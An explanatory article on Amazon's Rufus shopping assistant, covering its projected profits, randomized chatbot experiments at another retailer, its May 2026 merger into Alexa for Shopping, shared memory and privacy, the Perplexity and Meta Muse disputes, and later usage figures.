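Amazon's internal planning documents projected operating profit from Rufus of over $700 million for 2025 and $1.2 billion for 2027. The AI Track's *Amazon Projects $700 Million Profit from AI Shopping Assistant Rufus* (2025), a secondhand summary, puts the 2025 projection at $711.7 million and Rufus's 2024 operating loss at an estimated $285 million.

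Amazon's North American business earned an operating profit of about 7% of sales in 2025. At that rate, $12 billion in extra sales would produce about $830 million in operating profit, which is close to the forecast. This only weakly supports the sales figure, because the forecast included advertising and also relied on downstream impact. If downstream impact was overstated, both numbers would be too high.

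Modern Retail noted that Jassy did not mention Rufus in his annual letter to shareholders, although the 5,000-word letter was largely about AI. The omission is weak evidence about sales, since Amazon would soon retire the name.

### Randomized experiments at another retailer

Another large online retailer ran the kind of experiment that Amazon has not published. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports on seven uses of generative AI at a shopping platform with customers in more than 100 countries. Between September 2023 and June 2024, the company gave each feature to a random group and compared the results with its usual practice. The paper does not name the platform. One of the five researchers worked there, and two others consulted for it during the study.

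The researchers had detailed sales data for five of the seven features. An asterisk marks results that were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

| Feature | What the comparison group had | Sales | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot for questions before a purchase | Automatic message that no help was available | +16.3% | +21.7% |
| Search that interprets the shopper's words | Basic translation of the words | +2.9% | +1.2% |
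| AI-written product descriptions | Existing descriptions, if any | +2.1% | +1.3% |
| Personalized marketing messages | Standard messages written by staff | +1.6%* | +3.0% |
| AI-written titles for Google ads | Sellers' own titles | -4.5%* | -2.3%* |

The chatbot is the closest to Rufus. Its experiment covered 44,614 customers who had asked a question about a product that the platform itself sold. Two-thirds of them got an answer from the chatbot and the rest got the automatic message. Both groups had asked a question, so the comparison avoids the problem with Amazon's 60% figure, which is that shoppers who used Rufus were more determined to buy than those who didn't.

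The share of customers who bought something rose from about 6% to 7.4%. That is a substantial effect, but only about a third as large as the difference Amazon reported. The average order size did not change significantly, so the chatbot raised sales mostly by getting people to buy who would otherwise have bought nothing. The true increase in sales could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 28%.

Part of the increase may have come from customers in the comparison group who bought less because they were annoyed at asking for help and being refused. Fang and colleagues therefore also compared customers who could talk to the chatbot, and then to a person if necessary, with customers who could talk only to a person. The first group spent 11.5% more. They treat this as a cautious minimum estimate of the chatbot's effect, but the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

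Rufus may have had a smaller effect than this chatbot. The platform's customers often shopped in a foreign language, and nearly half of the products it sold itself had little or no written description. In the experiment with AI-written descriptions, sales rose by 6.5% for products that had started with fewer than 50 words of text and did not rise significantly for the others. Amazon's listings usually include a lot of text, along with reviews and customers' answers to questions. Across the platform's experiments, the gains were also concentrated among people who had bought little there before, while many of Amazon's customers have shopped with it for years.

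However, the platform tested its chatbot in late 2023. By 2025 Rufus used much newer models and could remember a customer's preferences, compare products and fill a cart, all of which might lead to more purchases.

The experiments also used returns and ratings to check whether customers regretted their purchases. Over the following year, customers in the chatbot group did not return significantly more of their orders. They gave slightly better ratings, but this difference was also not significant at the 5% level. Amazon has not published return rates for purchases made with Rufus, which would help show whether the chatbot led people to products they wanted or just got them to buy more.

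The chatbot's 16.3% sales increase makes Amazon's claim look possible. Suppose again that shoppers used Rufus on 10% of trips and were 60% more likely to buy on them, but that Rufus itself raised sales on those trips by only 16.3%, and the rest of the difference arose because these shoppers were already more likely to buy. Rufus would then add about $12 billion in sales a year, the same as Amazon's figure. But this match depends on the guess of 10%. The figure would be about $6 billion if people used Rufus on 5% of trips and $24 billion if they used it on 20%, and Amazon has never published the real share.

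## Why and how Alexa for Shopping replaced Rufus in May 2026

On 13 May 2026, Amazon announced Alexa for Shopping, which combined Rufus with its voice assistant Alexa+ and replaced the Rufus name in the United States. Two weeks earlier, Amazon had given investors its last growth figures for Rufus. Amazon released Alexa for Shopping to US customers over the following week in its shopping app, on its website and on the Echo Show, its smart speaker with a screen. Anyone signed in to an Amazon account could use it for free, without a Prime membership or an Echo.

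### What changed and what carried over

In the app, a cursive A replaced Rufus's chat-bubble icon. Shoppers could tap it to open a chat window, much as before, or type a question into the main search bar.

Alexa for Shopping reused much of Rufus. Amazon said that Rufus would keep powering parts of the service behind the scenes, according to GeekWire's *Amazon unifies Alexa and Rufus as AI rivals move into online shopping*. MediaPost's *Amazon Shifts Strategy, Replaces Rufus With Alexa Shopping Agent* adds that Amazon planned to use Rufus's recommendation technology and shopping history for certain questions. Modern Retail found the new tool very similar to Rufus in practice and considered it mostly a package of features that Amazon had been testing or gradually releasing for months.

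| | Rufus in early May 2026 | Alexa for Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Name and icon | Rufus, chat bubbles | Alexa, a cursive A |
| Where shoppers typed questions | A separate chat window | The chat window or the main search bar |
| Memory | Activity and chats in Amazon's store | The same, plus conversations with Alexa elsewhere |
| Price history | Up to a year | Up to a year |
| Scheduled actions | Yes | Yes |
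| Auto Buy and Buy for Me | Yes | Yes |
| Official status | Beta | No beta label |

Three of the functions that Amazon listed as new or enhanced on 13 May predated the announcement. PPC Land's *Amazon merges Rufus and Alexa into one shopping assistant* (2026) reports that Amazon had announced two of them, the year-long price history and scheduled actions, for Rufus on 1 May. The third, AI overviews in search results, had already reached millions of customers.

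### Retired or renamed

Press reports mostly described the change as the end of Rufus. Bloomberg Law wrote that the new tool "supplants" Rufus, and EMARKETER's *Amazon unifies Alexa+ and Rufus under new ‘Alexa for Shopping’ brand* described Amazon as "retiring the Rufus brand". This is a reasonable description, because shoppers could no longer find Rufus in the app in June, and its replacement could draw on conversations that Rufus had never had access to.

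Amazon presents the change as a continuation. It added a line to its November 2025 page about Rufus saying that the assistant "was renamed", and left the rest of the page in place, including the description of what Rufus could do. The technology and nearly all the functions did carry over. The analyst Juozas Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that the change was "a graduation party for Rufus", because Amazon had finally removed the beta label.

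The word "renamed" also helps Amazon commercially, because the company can apply Rufus's two years of growth figures to the new assistant. It is still the more accurate word for people who only chatted with Rufus in the app. It fits less well for Echo owners, who gained something that neither assistant had offered alone.

### The shared memory and the broken dishwasher

Since late 2025, Rufus had remembered what customers bought, browsed and told it in Amazon's store. Alexa kept a separate record of what people said to it at home. The merger let the shopping assistant and Alexa at home use each other's information.

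Amazon illustrates this with a dishwasher:

1. A customer asks Alexa+ on an Echo Show about the best detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. From this, the assistant learns what kind of dishwasher the customer owns.
2. Some time later the machine stops working. The customer types into the search bar of the shopping app that an E07 error code is flashing.
3. The assistant looks up the code for that type of dishwasher. It replies that the code signals a drying problem and suggests things to try before calling a technician.
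4. The customer resets the dishwasher, and it works again.

The customer never mentions Bosch in the app. Manufacturers use different error codes, so without the brand the assistant would have had to ask for it or guess.

The example also shows how the memory could go wrong. If the customer had been buying pods for a parent's dishwasher, the assistant would have stored the wrong brand and given its advice just as confidently. Amazon wrote the example, and no one appears to have tested how often the assistant recalls the right fact.

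Information also moves from the store to Echo devices in the home. A shopper who finds a laptop too expensive can set a price alert in the app. When the price drops, an Echo announces it, and the shopper can tell Alexa to buy the laptop. This is convenient for someone who lives alone, but in a shared home the announcement could spoil a surprise present.

### Questions in the search bar

Shoppers no longer had to know that the assistant existed to use it. The software checked whether text typed into the search bar was a question and, if so, the assistant could answer. Amazon's examples include "Breville Barista Express vs Pro", a comparison of two coffee machines, and "When did I last order AA batteries?"

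The first Rufus beta also took questions and searches in one box, before Amazon moved the chatbot behind an icon. Now that they share a box again, telling them apart matters more. "Breville Barista Express vs Pro" has no verb or question mark, so the software has little to identify it as a question. Rufus had trouble with a similar decision in the Cornell dialect test, when questions lacked the word "is". Amazon has not published how often the new search bar mistakes a question for a search, or the reverse.

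### Overviews and comparisons

An AI overview is a short generated summary at the top of the search results. It describes a product category and what to look for, so someone who searches for tents might read about seasons and sizes before the listings. Amazon also placed overviews on product pages.

These summaries appeared before the listings without shoppers having to ask for them. The order probably matters, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment, summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews. A summary that leaves out an important drawback could therefore influence many people who never chose to consult an AI.

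Shoppers could also select several products in the search results and have the assistant compare their features, prices and reviews. Comparison had been a weak point of Rufus in Hypotenuse AI's 2025 test. The new layout at least puts matching facts side by side, though their accuracy still depends on the listings. For a large purchase such as a television, the assistant could write a longer shopping guide using information from Amazon and the wider web.

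### A year of prices and scheduled actions

Shoppers could see a year of price history for hundreds of millions of products through a "Price History" link on the product page. The link probably mattered as much as the extra months, because shoppers no longer had to know they could ask for the history. PYMNTS's *Amazon's Alexa Offers Customers 365-Day View of Price History* (2026) still described the yearly view as a new expansion on 30 June.

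A scheduled action is an instruction that the assistant carries out later, once or repeatedly. To create one, the customer taps a plus sign next to the message bar and describes the task. Simple examples include adding children's snacks to the cart every month and sending an alert when a favorite author publishes a book.

It can also have conditions. In one of Amazon's examples, the assistant adds a sunscreen to the cart if the price falls to $10 and the customer has not bought any in the past two months. If the customer bought a bottle in May and the price reaches $10 in June, the assistant does not add the sunscreen then, but it does in August if the price is still $10.

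The second condition keeps the customer from buying more of something they already have, which a price trigger alone would not prevent. It only works for purchases from Amazon, since the assistant has no record of a bottle bought at a pharmacy. The customer still has to review the cart and pay, whereas Auto Buy places the order itself, so a mistake in a scheduled action is easier to catch.

### What Amazon shares and what customers can delete

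The dishwasher example depends on Amazon keeping a record of a conversation about detergent. Axios's main reservation about the new assistant was that it "relies heavily" on Amazon retaining people's shopping and conversation history across devices.

Alexa for Shopping remembers conversations across Amazon's store website and app, Echo devices, the Alexa app, Alexa.com, Fire tablets and Fire TV, according to Amazon's help page *About Alexa for Shopping*. It keeps the context for the profile that is logged in, so two people with separate profiles should have separate memories. The page does not explain what happens when someone, such as a guest or a child, talks to an Echo under another person's profile.

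Customers have two main ways to see what Amazon holds about them. They can ask the assistant what details it has about them, such as family members, pets, interests and dietary needs. They can also open their Alexa history to see their conversations, including those about shopping.

Amazon's descriptions of what customers can do with these records vary. In its US announcement, it wrote that customers could "view and update" the personal details. Six months later, it told Blake that customers in Canada could also remove them. On its help page, Amazon says customers can "review and manage" their conversations but doesn't explain what managing includes.

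Deleting one record may not remove a fact. Information about the customer's Bosch dishwasher could come from a conversation, a stored detail or an order for a spare part, and Amazon does not explain whether deleting one affects the others. Neither the announcement nor the help page describes a setting that lets customers use the assistant in the store but keep it separate from Alexa at home. The help page advises customers not to share sensitive information with Alexa if they do not want Amazon to use it.

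The merged record is also more useful to advertisers. PPC Land points out that a brand someone mentions to an Echo could appear in a shopping app recommendation days later. Amazon already had the data from Echo conversations and from the shopping app, but in separate products.

### Amazon's reason for the merger

Amazon's Rajiv Mehta told GeekWire that customers kept starting a shopping "mission" in one place and having to restart it in another. This happened because Rufus and Alexa did not share memory or context. Mehta gave the example of a parent helping with a child's science fair project, who could now work out the idea of a homemade volcano with Alexa on an Echo, then open the app and ask for the supplies without explaining the project again.

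This annoyance is believable, although Amazon has not published how many customers experienced it. It explains why the company connected the two memories, but not why Amazon had to drop the name Rufus, because two assistants with different names could have shared one memory.

### Analysts' reasons

Kaziukėnas told Modern Retail that it made more sense for Amazon to have one assistant than "two assistants that seemingly can do similar things". The overlap had grown that year. Rufus could now place orders, and in February Amazon had made Alexa+ free for all US Prime members, so many customers had both.

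The Next Web's *Amazon puts Alexa inside the search bar as agentic commerce heats up* adds that running two assistants was expensive and confused customers, but it gives no cost figures. Any savings may be modest, since Amazon still runs Alexa+ separately for everything other than shopping. A customer who asks the shopping assistant to turn on the living room lights may have to go to the Alexa app.

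Once Amazon had decided on a single assistant, Alexa was the easy choice of name because far more people had heard of it than of Rufus. Kaziukėnas expected this familiarity to increase use. Jassy's 2026 letter to shareholders did not mention Rufus but mentioned Alexa six times.

Alexa's fame has not always led people to shop with it, however. The Information reported that only 2% of people with Alexa devices had bought something by voice in 2018, a figure Amazon disputed. Amazon has since told Modern Retail that customers make three times as many purchases on Alexa+ devices as on the original Alexa. That could still be a small number, and early Alexa+ users may already have been keener shoppers. People who use Alexa mainly as a kitchen timer may not think of it as a shopping adviser. But text answers in a search bar avoid most of the problems of voice shopping, such as having to choose a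 jacket without seeing it.

Putting the assistant in the search bar probably increased its reach more than renaming it did. But Amazon could have put Rufus there without renaming it, so the move explains the later growth better than it explains the merger.

### Competition for the first question

Shoppers were also taking their questions elsewhere. The Next Web lists several rivals that had begun to handle purchases as well as research:

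- OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout in September 2025, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT.
- Google was adding purchases to its Gemini assistant, with retailers including Walmart and Wayfair.
- Perplexity offered checkout through PayPal at more than 5,000 merchants.
- Alibaba had built its Qwen AI into Taobao, its Chinese shopping site.

These efforts had mixed results. GeekWire reports that OpenAI scaled back its checkout feature in March 2026 because few people used it. Amazon was therefore not losing many sales to chatbots when it replaced Rufus. The greater worry was that people would start asking ChatGPT what to buy and come to Amazon only to pay, if at all.

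That would hurt Amazon's advertising even if its sales held up. If another company's assistant has already compared the products and chosen one, nobody sees the sponsored listings. The Next Web considers advertising the main thing Alexa for Shopping is meant to protect. Amazon's treatment of other companies' agents supports that reading but doesn't prove it, since Amazon would have wanted a better assistant even if it sold no ads.

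The overlap between Rufus and Alexa best explains why Amazon dropped the Rufus name, because it is the only listed problem that a second brand would have made worse. Competition better explains why Amazon gave the new assistant the most valuable spot in its store.

### The Perplexity case

Outside shopping agents are other companies' AI agents that shop in Amazon's store for users. Perplexity's Comet web browser includes one. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that the agent broke the store's rules and interfered with the measurement of ad views. In March 2026 a federal judge issued a preliminary injunction barring the agent from Amazon while the case continued. The appeals court then put at least part of that order on hold.

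On 4 August 2026 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw the injunction out. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, sets out the reasoning, which depends on how the agent works:

1. A user asks Comet's assistant to find a product on Amazon.
2. The browser, which runs on the user's own computer, requests the page from Amazon and displays it.
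3. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
4. The servers send back instructions, such as where to click, and the assistant follows them in the browser.

Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. To win, it had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's computers without authorization and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The lower court had accepted that Amazon met the loss threshold. The appeals judges disagreed with the lower court about access, holding that the law applies to people, that the assistant is a tool, and that the person using it enters Amazon's site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

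Perplexity had likened its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address and card number at checkout. Amazon answered that the assistant does much more than a browser that passively displays pages, and that Perplexity itself had compared it to an efficient human shopper. The judges held only that receiving screenshots and sending back instructions does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's servers, and did not decide which comparison was better.

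The panel also wrote, in considering the public interest, that an injunction would reduce consumer choice and "needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The decision applies only to agents that work through a browser on the shopper's own machine. A court might rule differently on an agent that visits a store from its maker's servers. The decision also left Amazon free to set rules in its terms of service. The case went back to the lower court, so neither side has won it.

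Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

Amazon then filed a new version of its complaint, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). If the accusation concerns how the agent reaches Amazon's site, it could reopen the central question, because the panel based its reasoning on a description of that access.

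### Amazon blocks Meta's Muse

Later in September, Amazon blocked Muse, a new AI agent from Meta. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the Amazon store from Muse, but Meta refused, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Blocks Shoppers From Using New Meta Agent* (2026). Amazon cited concerns about security, privacy and transparency, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026).

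Amazon could no longer use the hacking law, so it relied on its Conditions of Use, the rules customers accept when they use the store. Websites usually turn away automated visitors by publishing a file called robots.txt that lists which programs should stay out. This did not help Amazon because the file identifies programs by name, and Muse had no such name to list (Manic, 2026, *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*).

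That makes Amazon's concern about transparency easier to understand. If a store cannot tell an agent from a customer, it cannot investigate the agent's mistakes or set separate limits for it. Security is also a fair concern, since an agent in a customer's account can access a stored card and home address.

One argument against the block is that shoppers who may ask a friend to order batteries from their account might reasonably expect to be able to ask software to do it. An independent agent could also compare Amazon's price with Walmart's, which Amazon has little reason to encourage. Retailers have complained about Amazon's own Buy for Me, so it is hard to see Amazon's objection to uninvited agents as a matter of principle.

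Amazon also argues that outside agents are not very good. In the spring, Jassy told investors that they lacked customers' shopping history and often got prices and product details wrong. He may well be right about prices. The missing history is partly Amazon's own doing, because an agent with access to customers' accounts could presumably see their past orders.

In October Jassy said that few customers were shopping through such agents yet, because the experience was "still not great, nor more convenient" than going to a retailer directly. Meta says that shopping is already the most common use of Muse. Both statements can be true if Muse has few users so far. *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026) reports both statements and some analysts' view that Muse will be a test for Amazon.

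TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too. Yet Jassy said in October that Amazon expected to work with general agents eventually. Both can be true if Amazon is waiting for terms it likes, for example on customer data or who shows the ads.

### The October figures

On 29 October 2026 Amazon gave its first large set of figures for Alexa for Shopping. It said more than 400 million customers had used the assistant in the previous 12 months, interactions had grown 570% over a year, and US customers who used it spent 50% more per order than those who did not.

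Alexa for Shopping did not exist for much of that time. If the 12 months ended with the quarter on 30 September, US customers were using Rufus for nearly seven and a half of them. The total exceeds the US population, so it must also include many people in other countries. In Japan and Canada, the assistant was still Rufus when Amazon announced the figure. The total may therefore include people who asked Rufus a single question and never saw Alexa for Shopping.

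The total is still evidence of growth. Amazon had reported over 300 million users for 2025. AiSeek's *Amazon、日本で買い物AIの名称を刷新* (2026), an AI-written digest of press reports, cites a Modern Retail figure of 350 million for the end of July. It is unclear how much of the later increase came from people who chose to use the assistant rather than people who typed a question into the search bar and got the assistant's answer.

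The same uncertainty affects the 570% growth in interactions, which means there were 6.7 times as many as a year earlier. Even if the number of users had doubled, the average user would have interacted more than three times as often. Some of this increase may be because the assistant became more useful. But Amazon has not defined an interaction, and a question in the search bar that would once have been an ordinary search could now count as one.

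The 50% figure has the same selection effect as the earlier claim about conversion. People are more likely to want advice on a $900 television than on a $9 pack of batteries. The assistant could also change how customers order. If it gathers a month of household supplies into one cart, a customer who used to place four $30 orders might place one $120 order, which would quadruple spending per order without changing total spending. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, a shopping chatbot did not significantly change the size of orders.

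Advertising grew 11% in the same quarter, which was slower than usual and below analysts' forecasts. Jassy said outside agents were not the cause and predicted a return to growth in the high teens over the holidays. Constantin's report does not mention whether Amazon's own assistant had drawn shoppers away from sponsored listings, the risk analysts had raised about Rufus in 2024.

### New functions and new countries

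By then Amazon had added more than 100 capabilities to the assistant. Many were closer to customer service than to shopping advice. Customers could ask it to edit gift registries, change delivery instructions, explain a charge or pause a recurring delivery. *Amazon adds over 100 Alexa for Shopping functions* (Walk-Morris, 2026) also lists managing subscriptions. These tasks will raise the number of interactions whether or not customers buy more.

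In November Amazon began a test that let invited US customers use the assistant by text message. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Adds Text Ordering to Alexa for Shopping in U.S. Rollout* (2026), customers link a phone number, then text a contact called "Alexa Shopping". They can build a cart by describing what they need, or send a photo to find similar items. Amazon planned to invite millions more within weeks.

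Customers in the countries that switched to the new name on 12 November did not get everything Americans had. In Japan, the price history covered only 90 days. Canadians got a full year, which Amazon had already announced in May for Rufus in Canada, the UK and India, according to PPC Land. But they had to wait for price alerts, which Amazon promised for the coming weeks and months. Until then, Blake noted, Canadians would typically use outside price trackers such as CamelCamelCamel.
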